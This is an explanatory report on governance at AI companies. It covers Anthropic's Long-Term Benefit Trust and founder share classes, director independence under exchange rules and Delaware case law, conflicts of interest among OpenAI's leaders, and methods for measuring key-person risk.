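Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, treats Anthropic as a controlled company, meaning one in which a single holder has most of the power to elect directors. That holder is the Trust, not the founders. This status exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's rules on board independence, including the requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, notes that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

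A nominating committee usually looks for and proposes new directors. Anthropic's also receives advance notice when the trustees are about to appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder who sits on the committee, has no vote on the appointment but can learn of it in time to object. Oddly, the Trust's independent power over the board is the legal reason a co-founder is allowed to serve on the committee.

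The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the Trust and neither an Anthropic executive. A board can normally take back the powers it gives a committee. OpenAI's safety committee is better protected because the company's agreement with California guarantees that the committee can halt a release.

### Who chooses the trustees

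The Trust has places for five trustees. Four were in office when Anthropic filed its final prospectus:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington.
- Ben Bernanke, an economist, chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and joined the Trust in July 2026.
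- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, joined in October.

Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, so three of the current four could fill the vacant seat. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors and said that they hold none of its equity. In an earlier announcement, however, Anthropic said that they choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic".

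Anthropic's board, which included the Amodeis, chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Shah, Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charity group Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Only Shah is still a trustee. The founders' influence over the membership has therefore become less direct, although the original trustees or their successors chose every later trustee.

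The present vacancy raises a different doubt about independence. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it opened in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might want a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who run it, and a ban on holding shares does not prevent this kind of conflict. Cuéllar's move is a single case, however, and there is no sign that it affected any of the Trust's decisions.

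Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current membership supports this. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but unlike Christiano, none of the four current trustees has made a career in it. Bernanke's experience of running a central bank in a crisis may be more useful than technical knowledge for judging directors, but it would be less useful if the trustees had to judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous.

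### What the Trust can and cannot do

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove its four directors. It also advises Anthropic's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI, and the company must tell it in advance about certain major steps. According to loops, under the charter in force before the listing, these steps included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the sale of a majority of the shares.

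According to Popular AI, the prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They do not approve new models or decide what Claude may refuse to do. If they thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade the directors to stop the release, or replace their own four directors with people who would.

Press reports have sometimes described a broader power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported just before the filing that the Trust could block important decisions. In 2023, Anthropic described only a right to advance notice. The two accounts are compatible if the directors do the blocking, by voting a plan down once the trustees know about it. That takes four votes on a full board, so the Trust's directors would all have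 to agree or win another director's vote.

The Trust also wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which assesses the company's progress towards its mission. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires.

### How shareholders could overrule the Trust

The Trust's power has limits, and for three years outsiders could not find out exactly what they were. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who had designed the Trust, described three ways to change the Trust. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the shareholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called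 this third route "a kind of failsafe", and the majority it required was to grow over time.

Because of the failsafe, an online post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders could not judge the Trust without knowing how large a majority was needed and who held the shares. The post also pointed to a clause that lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust agreement. The members of the public who are supposed to benefit cannot enforce it, just as they cannot enforce Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation.

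The often-quoted failsafe threshold of 75% of the voting power applied only until November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), a machine-checked summary. The calculation excluded the Trust's own stock and non-voting preferred stock. While that threshold applied, there was also a second route, which depended on majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock, so the founders and the private investors might have been able to act with less than 75% of the total.

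The listing changed whose support the founders need to overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to do so together. This is consistent with Class E stock, which gives employees a vote on a few specified matters. The exact percentages for an override are in the trust agreement, which Anthropic first published as exhibit 99.1 to its October filing, alongside the founders' agreement.

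The founders cannot remove the Trust's protections without the employees' support, so trustees who want to resist the founders need much of the staff to trust them more than the people who run the company. OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly supported their chief executive against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's staff might also side with the founders. Rijo found that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a rival, so anyone who leaves for a competitor over a disagreement with the founders also loses the vote. But many people join Anthropic because of its mission, and a plan to weaken the Trust for profit could turn them against the founders.

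### When the founders leave

The Class F share ends once the number of founders in the LLC, originally seven, has been below three for 90 days. Four founders can therefore leave without ending it, and a fifth departure starts the 90-day period. After four departures, the remaining three would still control 50.1% of the general vote, and any two of them would be a majority. This arrangement makes founder control much less dependent on one person's health or career than at companies where a single founder holds the special shares, but it can also leave the deciding vote to very few people.

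When the Class F share ends, the Class A holders take over the general vote, which elects three directors. The Trust still elects the other four because its Class T share has no expiry date, so the Class A holders do not gain control of the company. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will then run Anthropic. This is true in that no other body could outvote the Trust's directors, but the trustees would still have no authority over daily management.

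The board then also becomes staggered, so directors serve three-year terms and about a third of them face election each year. Staggered boards were once a common defense against hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one annual election gains only a few seats. If each year's group included one of the three directors elected by Class A holders, a buyer would have to win three annual elections to fill all three seats, and the Trust's directors would still outnumber the buyer's. Most large American companies now elect every director each year, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders on matters such as pay and strategy.

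Anthropic also planned for the possibility of the Trust's share ending up with someone who does not support its mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions would be a weak substitute for trustees who cared about the mission, because they leave directors so much discretion.

### Protection from investors and from founders

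The best argument for the arrangement is the amount of money Anthropic needs. It has commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. A company so dependent on investors will face pressure to release products quickly, and under an ordinary structure they could replace the directors if a delay for safety reasons lowered the share price. Anthropic's investors can sell their shares or sue, but they cannot vote the board out. The filing discloses the risk to them, which is that the company may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests even in the long term.

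Another advantage is that several people share control. Reuters contrasts Anthropic with Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose own listing in 2026 concentrated power in Musk. At Anthropic, four founders could outvote the chief executive in the LLC, and four directors chosen by the Trust could dismiss him. The founders could not then vote those directors out at a shareholders' meeting.

Critics such as those Kahn mentions object that public shareholders have little say over Anthropic's direction. The objection is weak as a complaint about fairness to investors, since anyone who buys the stock can read this in the prospectus. A more serious concern is losing the pressure that shareholders sometimes put on a company to do less harm. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise such issues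 at its annual meetings. If Anthropic's founders misjudged a danger in the same way, a similar campaign by its public shareholders would fail no matter how many joined.

Anthropic's structure therefore protects the mission better against investors than against the founders. Two of the founders run the company and sit on the board, and all seven share the deciding vote on three directors. Only the Trust can outvote them on the board, and the founders may be able to overrule the Trust if the employees agree. Anthropic defends this arrangement in the filing by calling the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have stayed together for more than five years, which is some evidence of a shared purpose but also makes them less likely to check one another.

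The Trust has appointed several directors, most recently Narasimhan. There is no publicly known case of it removing a director or of its appointees outvoting the founders on an important question. In 2023, Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend the design to others.

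## What makes a director independent, and where conflicts arise

A director is independent if they are not an executive and have no tie to the company or its managers that would bias their judgment. Stock exchanges, courts and mission-driven companies look for different ties, so a director can pass any one of their tests and fail another. The exchanges look mainly for jobs and payments, while Delaware judges also consider friendships and debts of gratitude. Anthropic's Trust and nonprofit law focus more on whether a person gains when the company makes money.

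### The stock exchanges' rules

Most companies listed on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) must have a majority of independent directors. The board decides who qualifies, after considering any relationship that might interfere with a director's judgment. Both exchanges also list ties that automatically disqualify a director, most of which count if they existed within the past three years. A director is not independent if the company employed them during that period, or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months of it for anything other than board service. Some of these ties also count when a close relative has them.

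Nasdaq and the NYSE set different limits on annual trade between a listed company and a business that one of its directors runs. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the annual revenue of the company receiving the payments or $200,000, whichever is higher. The NYSE's is 2% of the annual revenue of the director's business or $1 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a director of a listed company with revenue of $13 billion also runs a start-up with revenue of $100 million, and the start-up buys $10 million of software a year from the listed company. Those purchases are far below Nasdaq's limit of $650 million but above the NYSE's limit of $2 million, so the director passes Nasdaq's test but fails the NYSE's.

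Only independent directors may sit on the audit committee, and a stricter federal rule bars them from taking consulting fees from the company. Independent directors must also oversee executives' pay and the choice of new directors. Controlled companies such as Anthropic do not need a majority of independent directors or independent pay and nominating committees, but they must still have an independent audit committee.

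These rules are easy to check, but they leave out a lot. Neither exchange automatically disqualifies a chief executive's old friend. Under the NYSE's guidance, owning even a large amount of stock does not by itself prevent a director from being independent, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management.

### Ties that Delaware courts consider

A Delaware court asks whether a director could judge a particular person or deal impartially. This question often arises in a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or managers. Deciding whether to sue is normally the board's job, so the shareholder must first show that at least half the directors could not make that decision fairly.

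*In re Oracle* (2003) concerned claims that four leaders of the software company Oracle, including its founder Larry Ellison, had sold shares while knowing that poor results were coming. Oracle asked two new directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the suit should continue, and they recommended ending it. But one defendant was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the two directors, another was an alumnus who had arranged large gifts to the university, and Ellison had given it money and was considering giving much more.

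Neither professor depended on the defendants for a living. The judge, Leo Strine, still refused to end the suit because he reasoned that friendship, collegiality and loyalty to an institution influence people, just as money does. The committee had to prove its own independence, so doubt about it was enough for him to rule against the committee. The defendants won the case in 2004, so the committee may have been right about the claims even though it was too close to the people it investigated.

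In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court considered whether a debt of gratitude could compromise a director's independence. Three people had died in 2015 after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, and a shareholder sued the company's leaders for failing to monitor food safety. A lower court dismissed the suit because the shareholder needed to show that one more director could not judge the claims impartially.

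The Supreme Court reversed that decision because of the ties between W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief, and the chief executive's family. The chief executive's father had hired Rankin as an assistant decades earlier, and the family had later led a campaign to name a college building after Rankin. He had once voted against the chief executive on whether the same person should chair the board and run the company, but the court thought it would be much harder for him to vote to sue someone whose family had made his career.

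### Tesla's board and Elon Musk

*Tornetta v. Musk* applied this approach to a whole board and a dominant chief executive. In 2018 Tesla's directors granted Musk a pay package initially valued at about $56 billion. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued. After a trial, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled in January 2024 that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of the grant, although he owned only 21.9% of its stock.

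Antonio Gracias, Tesla's lead independent director, was a close friend of Musk and had invested heavily in his companies. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the pay committee, was another longtime friend. Todd Maron, Tesla's general counsel and an important go-between in the talks, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. McCormick also thought Musk's status kept the board from bargaining at arm's length, because a celebrated founder whom directors consider irreplaceable can create a "distortion field", as the law firm Katten quotes her. Since Musk was a controller and the directors were not independent of him, the defendants had to prove that the pay package was entirely fair. McCormick cancelled the package because they failed to do so.

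The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package on 19 December 2025. According to O'Connell (2025), the justices had "varying views" on whether the defendants had done wrong, but they agreed that cancelling the package was the wrong remedy. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission* (Bell, Kristy and Grasso) reports that the court awarded Tornetta $1 in damages and left open many questions about when a shareholder counts as a controller. The Supreme Court therefore neither endorsed nor rejected McCormick's findings about the directors' ties.

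### How Delaware made independence easier to presume

Delaware had already changed the law by the time of that appeal, enacting Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) in March 2025 amid concern that companies were leaving the state because of rulings like McCormick's. Under the amended Section 144 of the Delaware Code, if a listed company's board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, courts must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which the director is not a party. A plaintiff can overcome this "heightened" presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest or relationship. The change gave boards more influence over the outcome of later lawsuits, because they are the ones who apply the exchange's criteria.

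SB 21 also narrowed the definition of a controlling stockholder. Someone who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the directors now counts as a controller only with at least a third of the voting power and managerial authority. Musk's 21.9% of Tesla in 2018 would have been too little. The law also loosened the requirements for committees that negotiate a controller's deal. The Delaware Supreme Court (2024) had allowed defendants the most lenient review only if every committee member was independent of the controller. SB 21 instead requires a committee of at least two directors whom the board has found disinterested, and approval by a majority of the members who are in fact disinterested.

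Anthropic's directors became eligible for the presumption when its shares began trading in November 2026, but OpenAI Group's directors will not be eligible unless the company lists its shares. The presumption also covers deals with a controlling stockholder if the board has checked the director's ties to that stockholder as well as to the company. Both the Founder LLC, which has most of the general vote, and the Trust, which chooses most of the board, appear to meet the statute's definition of a controlling stockholder. The fact that either of them voted for a director is not in itself evidence that the director is biased in its favour.

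### What the courts have done with the new law

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on 27 February 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Four months later, Vice Chancellor Lori Will issued the first ruling to apply the heightened presumption, in *Ayers v. Foley* (2026). The title insurer Fidelity National Financial had given its founder and chairman, William Foley, $50 million in stock to stay for three years, after he had told a reporter he was trying to move away from his public companies. Foley had asked for $60 million. Even by the plaintiff's account, five of the eleven directors were independent of Foley, so the plaintiff had to show that all of the other six, including Foley, were unable to judge the grant impartially.

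Will found the evidence against three of those five too weak and dismissed the claims over the grant. Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* lists the ties she considered insufficient, including shared board seats and overlapping investments. She wrote that "a collection of trivial facts" could not defeat the presumption by its volume. But she let claims over the directors' own pay continue against those who had approved it, because the presumption does not protect parties to the deal.

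Her ruling makes it harder to argue, as in *Oracle*, that several modest connections together compromise a director's independence. A plaintiff could still use a single strong tie, such as Rankin's gratitude to the family that ran Blue Bell, and the statute's definition of a material relationship is broad enough to include friendship.

Other plaintiffs have had more success attacking how a board behaved. In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, decided in August 2026, a chief executive had allegedly leaked confidential information to his father's company during merger talks. He resigned but stayed on the board, which again gave him access to such information without safeguards, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026). SB 21 protects a board's approval only if the board acted in good faith and without gross negligence, and the judge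 thought gross negligence was plausible. Most of the directors still escaped the suit because they were disinterested and nobody had accused them of bad faith, according to the opinion on the Delaware Courts website. Only the chief executive and a director who had secretly negotiated a consulting deal had to answer claims that they had breached their duties.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster went further in October, when he blocked a plan to preserve the voting control of the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. He accepted that the committee's members were independent and had not been negligent, but found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove the committee had acted to appease the founders (Law360, *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*). Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) object in *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery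 Court* that bad faith in Delaware has always meant knowing neglect of duty, and that Laster inferred it from weak evidence such as the directors' use of the messaging app Signal and the chief executive's temper.

Their complaint is mainly about the evidence. A committee that knowingly put the founders' wishes before the company's interests would be disloyal even by the older definition. Cloudflare has asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the plan in an expedited appeal (Cedar News, *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring*, 2026). If Laster's approach survives, directors with no disqualifying ties will still have to show that they bargained.

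Boards that follow the prescribed steps can still expect to win in court. InvestmentNews' *Delaware court tosses stockholder challenge to Silver Lake's Zuora deal* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed a challenge to the investment firm Silver Lake's purchase of the software company Zuora. The sale required approval from an independent committee and a majority of the minority shareholders.

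Independence matters even more at a public benefit corporation, because its directors' balancing decisions get special protection only if the directors are informed and disinterested. The judge in the MPower case, *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), did not decide whether a stricter standard of review would apply if a plaintiff overcame that protection.

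### Independence from the company's profits

Investors in an ordinary company usually want directors to own its shares, because directors then lose money when the shareholders do. For someone who is supposed to put a mission ahead of profit, owning shares creates a conflict of interest. That is why Anthropic's trustees hold none of its equity, and why OpenAI limited voting by directors who had a stake in its capped-profit company.

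US tax law forbids charities from passing their earnings to insiders. California law also limits who can govern public benefit nonprofits incorporated there. At most 49% of the directors may be people the organisation has paid in the past year for work other than serving as a director, or relatives of those people.

Three invented directors show how the tests can disagree:

| Director | Exchange rules | Delaware courts | No stake in profits |
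|---|---|---|---|
| Left a job at the company two years ago; owns no shares and has no contact with its managers | Fails | Probably passes | Passes |
| The chief executive's closest friend; has no money in the company | Can pass | Probably fails when judging the chief executive | Passes |
| Owns a large block of shares; barely knows the managers | Can pass | Usually passes | Fails |

Anthropic bars its trustees from owning shares in the company, but the ban does not cover the board below them, and two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, own large stakes. Even someone who owns no shares can profit from a company, for example by owning part of one of its suppliers.

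### The outside interests of OpenAI's leaders

Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. He passed the profit test on its narrowest reading, though as chief executive he cannot be an independent director under the exchanges' rules. His outside investments are a bigger problem. A document shown in court on 12 May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, listed his holdings of more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The companies include Helion Energy, the payments company Stripe and the chipmaker Cerebras Systems, according to Outlook Business.

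Helion is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, which no company has yet done commercially. GeekWire reports that Altman became its chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was negotiating to buy large amounts of electricity from Helion, and that Altman was staying out of the talks. A big contract from OpenAI could raise the value of his stake long before Helion delivered any power.

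OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy more than $10 billion of computing capacity from the chipmaker Cerebras. Cerebras's listing in May could eventually bring OpenAI more than $5 billion, according to Weinberg's *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers*. The purchase may therefore have been good for both OpenAI and its chief executive, Altman, who had an interest in Cerebras. But OpenAI might have reached a better deal with a supplier in which he had no interest, so its gain does not show whether the conflict did any harm.

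Press reports also name Adam D'Angelo, a director on both OpenAI boards, as a Cerebras shareholder. The stock exchanges' automatic limits on business between two companies apply to a director of one who runs or controls the other, so a small shareholding would not disqualify him. A Delaware court would ask whether the holding was large enough to affect his judgment of the Cerebras contract. He could therefore have a conflict over Cerebras and still be independent on most other questions.

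OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, a chatbot company that uses OpenAI's models and competes with OpenAI for some business customers. Under Nasdaq's rules, Sierra could pay OpenAI hundreds of millions of dollars a year before Taylor automatically lost his independent status. Under the NYSE's rules, the limit would depend on Sierra's revenue, which is far smaller than OpenAI's. OpenAI has described all its directors except Altman as independent, and its agreement with California lets the Group's board decide who qualifies.

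If OpenAI lists its shares, it will probably be a controlled company, because the Foundation appoints the whole board. The exchange would then excuse it from having an independent majority, but the agreement with California would still require one.

### Recusal and its limits

Delaware law does not require a director with a conflict to withdraw from the decision. Under Section 144, a deal with a director's other company is protected from challenge over the conflict if the director discloses the material facts and a majority of the disinterested directors approves the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. This holds even if the interested director takes part in the meeting and votes. Any duty to withdraw must therefore come mainly from the company's own rules.

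OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, and an audit committee reviews potential conflicts involving its directors and officers. Altman testified in May 2026 that he had stayed out of discussions where he might have a conflict, and called this routine corporate practice. He has repeatedly denied that his investments influenced OpenAI's decisions. Taylor has said he withdraws when Sierra's and OpenAI's interests overlap.

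Recusal works best for a part-time director, whose colleagues can decide without them. A chief executive who withdraws still manages the employees negotiating the deal, and they may know which result their boss would prefer. Decisions about spending on chips and electricity are also among OpenAI's most important, so each recusal removes its chief executive from work he would normally lead. Selling the stakes or putting them under someone else's control would deal with the conflict more completely.

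### Congress and the state attorneys general

In a letter on 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on how its audit committee identifies and prevents conflicts, all documents since 2015 about the audit committee, and the company's current and past conflict policies. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*, the House committee, chaired by the Republican James Comer, is investigating whether money from nonprofits flows into start-ups and inflates their valuations, and its findings may lead to legislation. The letter is an early request for basic records and makes no finding against Altman.

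Four days later, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine others wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asking it to examine OpenAI's filings closely if the company goes public. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* quotes their accusation that Altman has "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". They argue that they should get involved because state pension funds would have little choice about owning the stock. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) explains that the funds would be "forced buyers" once OpenAI joined the pooled investments they hold.

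In July, Fortune (2026) published a commentary by EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. The coalition wanted the SEC to pause OpenAI's public offering, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully disclosed its governance risks. It was worried because the SEC had proposed lighter disclosure rules for the most valuable new listings. Under the SEC's long-standing rules, a company going public must describe any deal above $120,000 from the past three financial years in which a director or executive has a material interest. A filing under those rules would give investors their first official account of what OpenAI has paid the companies its leaders partly own.

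## Key-person risk and how it is measured

Key-person risk is the loss a company would suffer if one person, or a small group, left, died or could not work. A prospectus must describe the main risks to the business, and at many technology companies dependence on a few people is one of them. This risk affects board independence because even directors with no conflicts of interest have little real power to dismiss a chief executive if they think the company would collapse without that person.

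### How insurers, investment funds and securities filings use the term

Insurers use the term "key-person risk" most narrowly. A company can buy a life or disability policy on an important employee and collect the payout if the employee dies or can no longer work. The company usually bases the amount of coverage on a multiple of the employee's pay, the profit they bring in or the cost of replacing them. The policy pays nothing if the employee resigns or the board dismisses them.

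Investment funds protect themselves against more kinds of departure. Investors in a venture capital or private equity fund commit money for years, largely because they trust particular managers, so the contract names those managers. If too many of them leave, or stop giving the fund most of their working time, the fund must stop making new investments. The Institutional Limited Partners Association, a trade body for fund investors, recommends that this suspension become permanent unless a large majority of investors votes within 180 days to lift it. Shareholders in a listed company have no comparable right. If Anthropic's founders left, its shareholders could sell their stock, but they could not require the company to freeze spending until they approved the new leaders.

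Securities filings cover every sort of departure but seldom estimate the probability or financial cost of one. A company that failed to mention its dependence on a founder could face a lawsuit if the founder left and the shares fell. Lawyers therefore put similar warnings in the filings of almost every technology company, so readers can infer little about the size of the risk from the presence of a warning.

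### What leaves with a leader

When a leader leaves, the company loses their skill, including knowledge that nobody has written down, such as why an expensive experiment failed. In research, this loss can be lasting. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) found that after 112 eminent life scientists died while still active, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower.

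Relationships with investors, suppliers and governments can also suffer when a key person leaves. A supply contract continues after the person who negotiated it has gone, but the supplier may be less willing to renew it or accept a late payment. Such trust is unusually valuable to Anthropic because it has commitments of about $900 billion.

The third possible loss is the staff who would follow the leader out, as most of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. Their departure makes the other losses worse, because a company normally replaces a leader's skill and contacts by promoting close colleagues. If those colleagues leave too, the board has to rebuild the team as well as find a chief executive.

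### Putting a figure on the risk

The expected annual loss from a key person's departure is *p* × *L* × *V*, where *p* is the chance that the person leaves during the year, *L* is the share of the company's value that their departure would destroy, and *V* is the company's value. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, its chief executive has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, and the departure would cost 20% of the company's value. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.20 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year.

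Those percentages are illustrative, but the $1 trillion is realistic. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, calls Anthropic a $1 trillion company. Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share for its public offering, which would value its roughly 17 billion shares at about $1.4 trillion. At that value, the same percentages would give an expected loss of $14 billion a year.

The company would lose nothing from this risk in most years and $200 billion in the year the chief executive left. The average of $10 billion a year is still useful for deciding how much to spend on precautions. If a well-prepared successor would halve the damage, from 20% to 10%, having one is worth up to $5 billion a year.

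A single value for *L* also hides large differences between kinds of departure. The same 5% and $10 billion could come from the following invented estimates:

| Reason for leaving | Chance in a year | Loss of value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious illness | 1% | 10% | $1 billion |
| Retirement or dismissal, with the staff staying | 3% | 15% | $4.5 billion |
| Move to a rival, with many staff following | 1% | 45% | $4.5 billion |

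In this example, a move to a rival is a third as likely as retirement or dismissal but contributes as much to the expected loss. Life insurance on the chief executive would cover the smallest part of the risk.

Loyalty also makes departures less independent of one another. Suppose each of Anthropic's seven voting co-founders had a 5% chance of leaving in a given year. If each decided independently, the chance of all seven leaving in the same year would be 0.05⁷, or less than one in a billion. If they would only leave together, the chance would be 5%. A close founding team is probably less likely to lose any one member, but more likely to lose several at once.

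The formula also leaves out harm to a company's mission, because *V* is the value to shareholders. A successor who dropped expensive safety work might raise the share price while damaging the mission, and the formula would count that as a gain.

### How an event study works

Researchers estimate the loss of value by looking at what a company's share price does when it unexpectedly loses a leader. The difficulty is that the whole market may have moved on the same day for other reasons. An event study removes that part of the change:

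1. Identify the event date, which is the first trading day when investors could react to the news.
2. Choose an earlier period, often about a year of trading days, and estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The usual model is *R* = *α* + *β* × *M*, where *R* is the share's return on a given day and *M* is the market's. The model's *α* is the share's usual return on a day when the market does not move, and *β* measures how strongly the share responds when it does.
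3. Put the market's return on the event date into the model to find the share's normal return for that day.
4. Subtract this from the actual return to get the abnormal return, *AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *M*).
5. Add up the abnormal returns over several days if the news may have leaked early or spread slowly.
6. Average the results over many companies and test whether chance alone could explain the average.

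Suppose a company's shares fall 6.5% on the day its founder dies, while the market falls 1%. If *α* is zero and *β* is 1.5, the normal return is −1.5% and the abnormal return is −5%. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is an abnormal loss of $50 billion.

The abnormal return reflects the difference between the old leader and the successor investors expect, as well as the cost of the disruption. It can therefore be zero even for a leader who contributed a lot, if investors expect the next one to do as well. The price also moves less if investors anticipated the departure. If they had given it a probability of *q*, the price moves by only (1 − *q*) times the full effect when the news arrives. For example, if they had put the probability at one half, a 5% fall would imply a full effect of 10%.

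A standard event study needs a share price record long enough to estimate *α* and *β*. OpenAI is unlisted, so nobody could run one on its own shares when its board dismissed Altman. Anthropic's shares had been trading for fewer than a dozen days by early December 2026, which is far too short.

### What executives' deaths and illnesses show

An executive's sudden death is useful for measuring key-person risk because neither the board nor the executive chooses the timing. Dismissals are less useful because boards tend to dismiss chief executives when a company is already in trouble, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the dismissal from that of the trouble.

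*An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (Johnson, Magee and colleagues, 1985) examined 53 deaths of senior executives at American companies. It detected no abnormal return on average, but share prices tended to rise when a founder died. One explanation is that founders can stay in charge after the company has outgrown their abilities, because they own too much of the stock for anyone to remove them. Their death may then allow new management or a takeover. The sample is small, especially once it is divided into founders and others. Anthropic's arrangements would block much of this effect, because if one founder died, the others would keep their majority of the general vote.

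If one company's shares rise 6% when its chief executive dies and another's fall 6%, the average reaction is zero, even though investors thought both executives mattered. *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* (Quigley, Crossland and Campbell, 2017) therefore measures the size of each reaction and ignores its direction. It covers 240 unexpected deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1950 and 2009, and finds that reactions grew markedly over that period. This is good evidence that investors came to think the identity of the chief executive matters more. It does not show that losing one became more harmful on average, because the measure counts rises and falls alike.

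Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) uses profits instead. It links Danish hospital records to company accounts and compares firms' profits when their chief executives were in hospital and when they were not. Because the executives usually returned to their jobs, the comparison separates the effect of their absence from the effect of a new leader's decisions.

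While chief executives were ill, profitability fell and investment changed, both significantly. The effects were larger at growing firms, family-controlled firms, firms with young chief executives, and firms in industries that depend on skilled people. No similar effect appeared when other senior executives were hospitalized. Most Danish companies are small, so the effect may differ in size at a company with thousands of employees. But the leading AI companies share several of the conditions that made it larger.

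Very young firms suffer the most severe losses. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, Becker and Hvide compared Norwegian companies whose founder and majority owner died in the early years with similar companies whose founder lived. Their data included more than 500 deaths. Four years after the death, sales were about 60% lower than at the comparison firms and employment was about 17% lower, and the affected companies were less likely to survive. Many of them had only a few employees, so the founder may have been the main salesperson and the main expert as well as the manager.

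OpenAI and Anthropic resemble these start-ups in age and founder control, but they have far more people who could take over the founder's work, so the 60% figure is too high to apply to them directly. The 1985 study's near-zero average is probably too low, since it comes mostly from older businesses whose factories and brands remained when an executive left.

### Why deaths are a poor guide to dismissals

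Unlike a death, a chief executive's departure can create a competitor. *How Much Are Differences in Managerial Ability Worth?* (Hayes and Schaefer, 1999) compared how share prices reacted to the two kinds of loss. After adjusting for the market, a company's share price fell by about 1.5% on average when another company hired away one of its managers, and rose by nearly 4% when a manager died suddenly. Hayes and Schaefer attribute the difference to rivals choosing the best managers to hire, whereas sudden deaths occur regardless of ability. The sample included only 29 deaths, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but the difference is in the expected direction.

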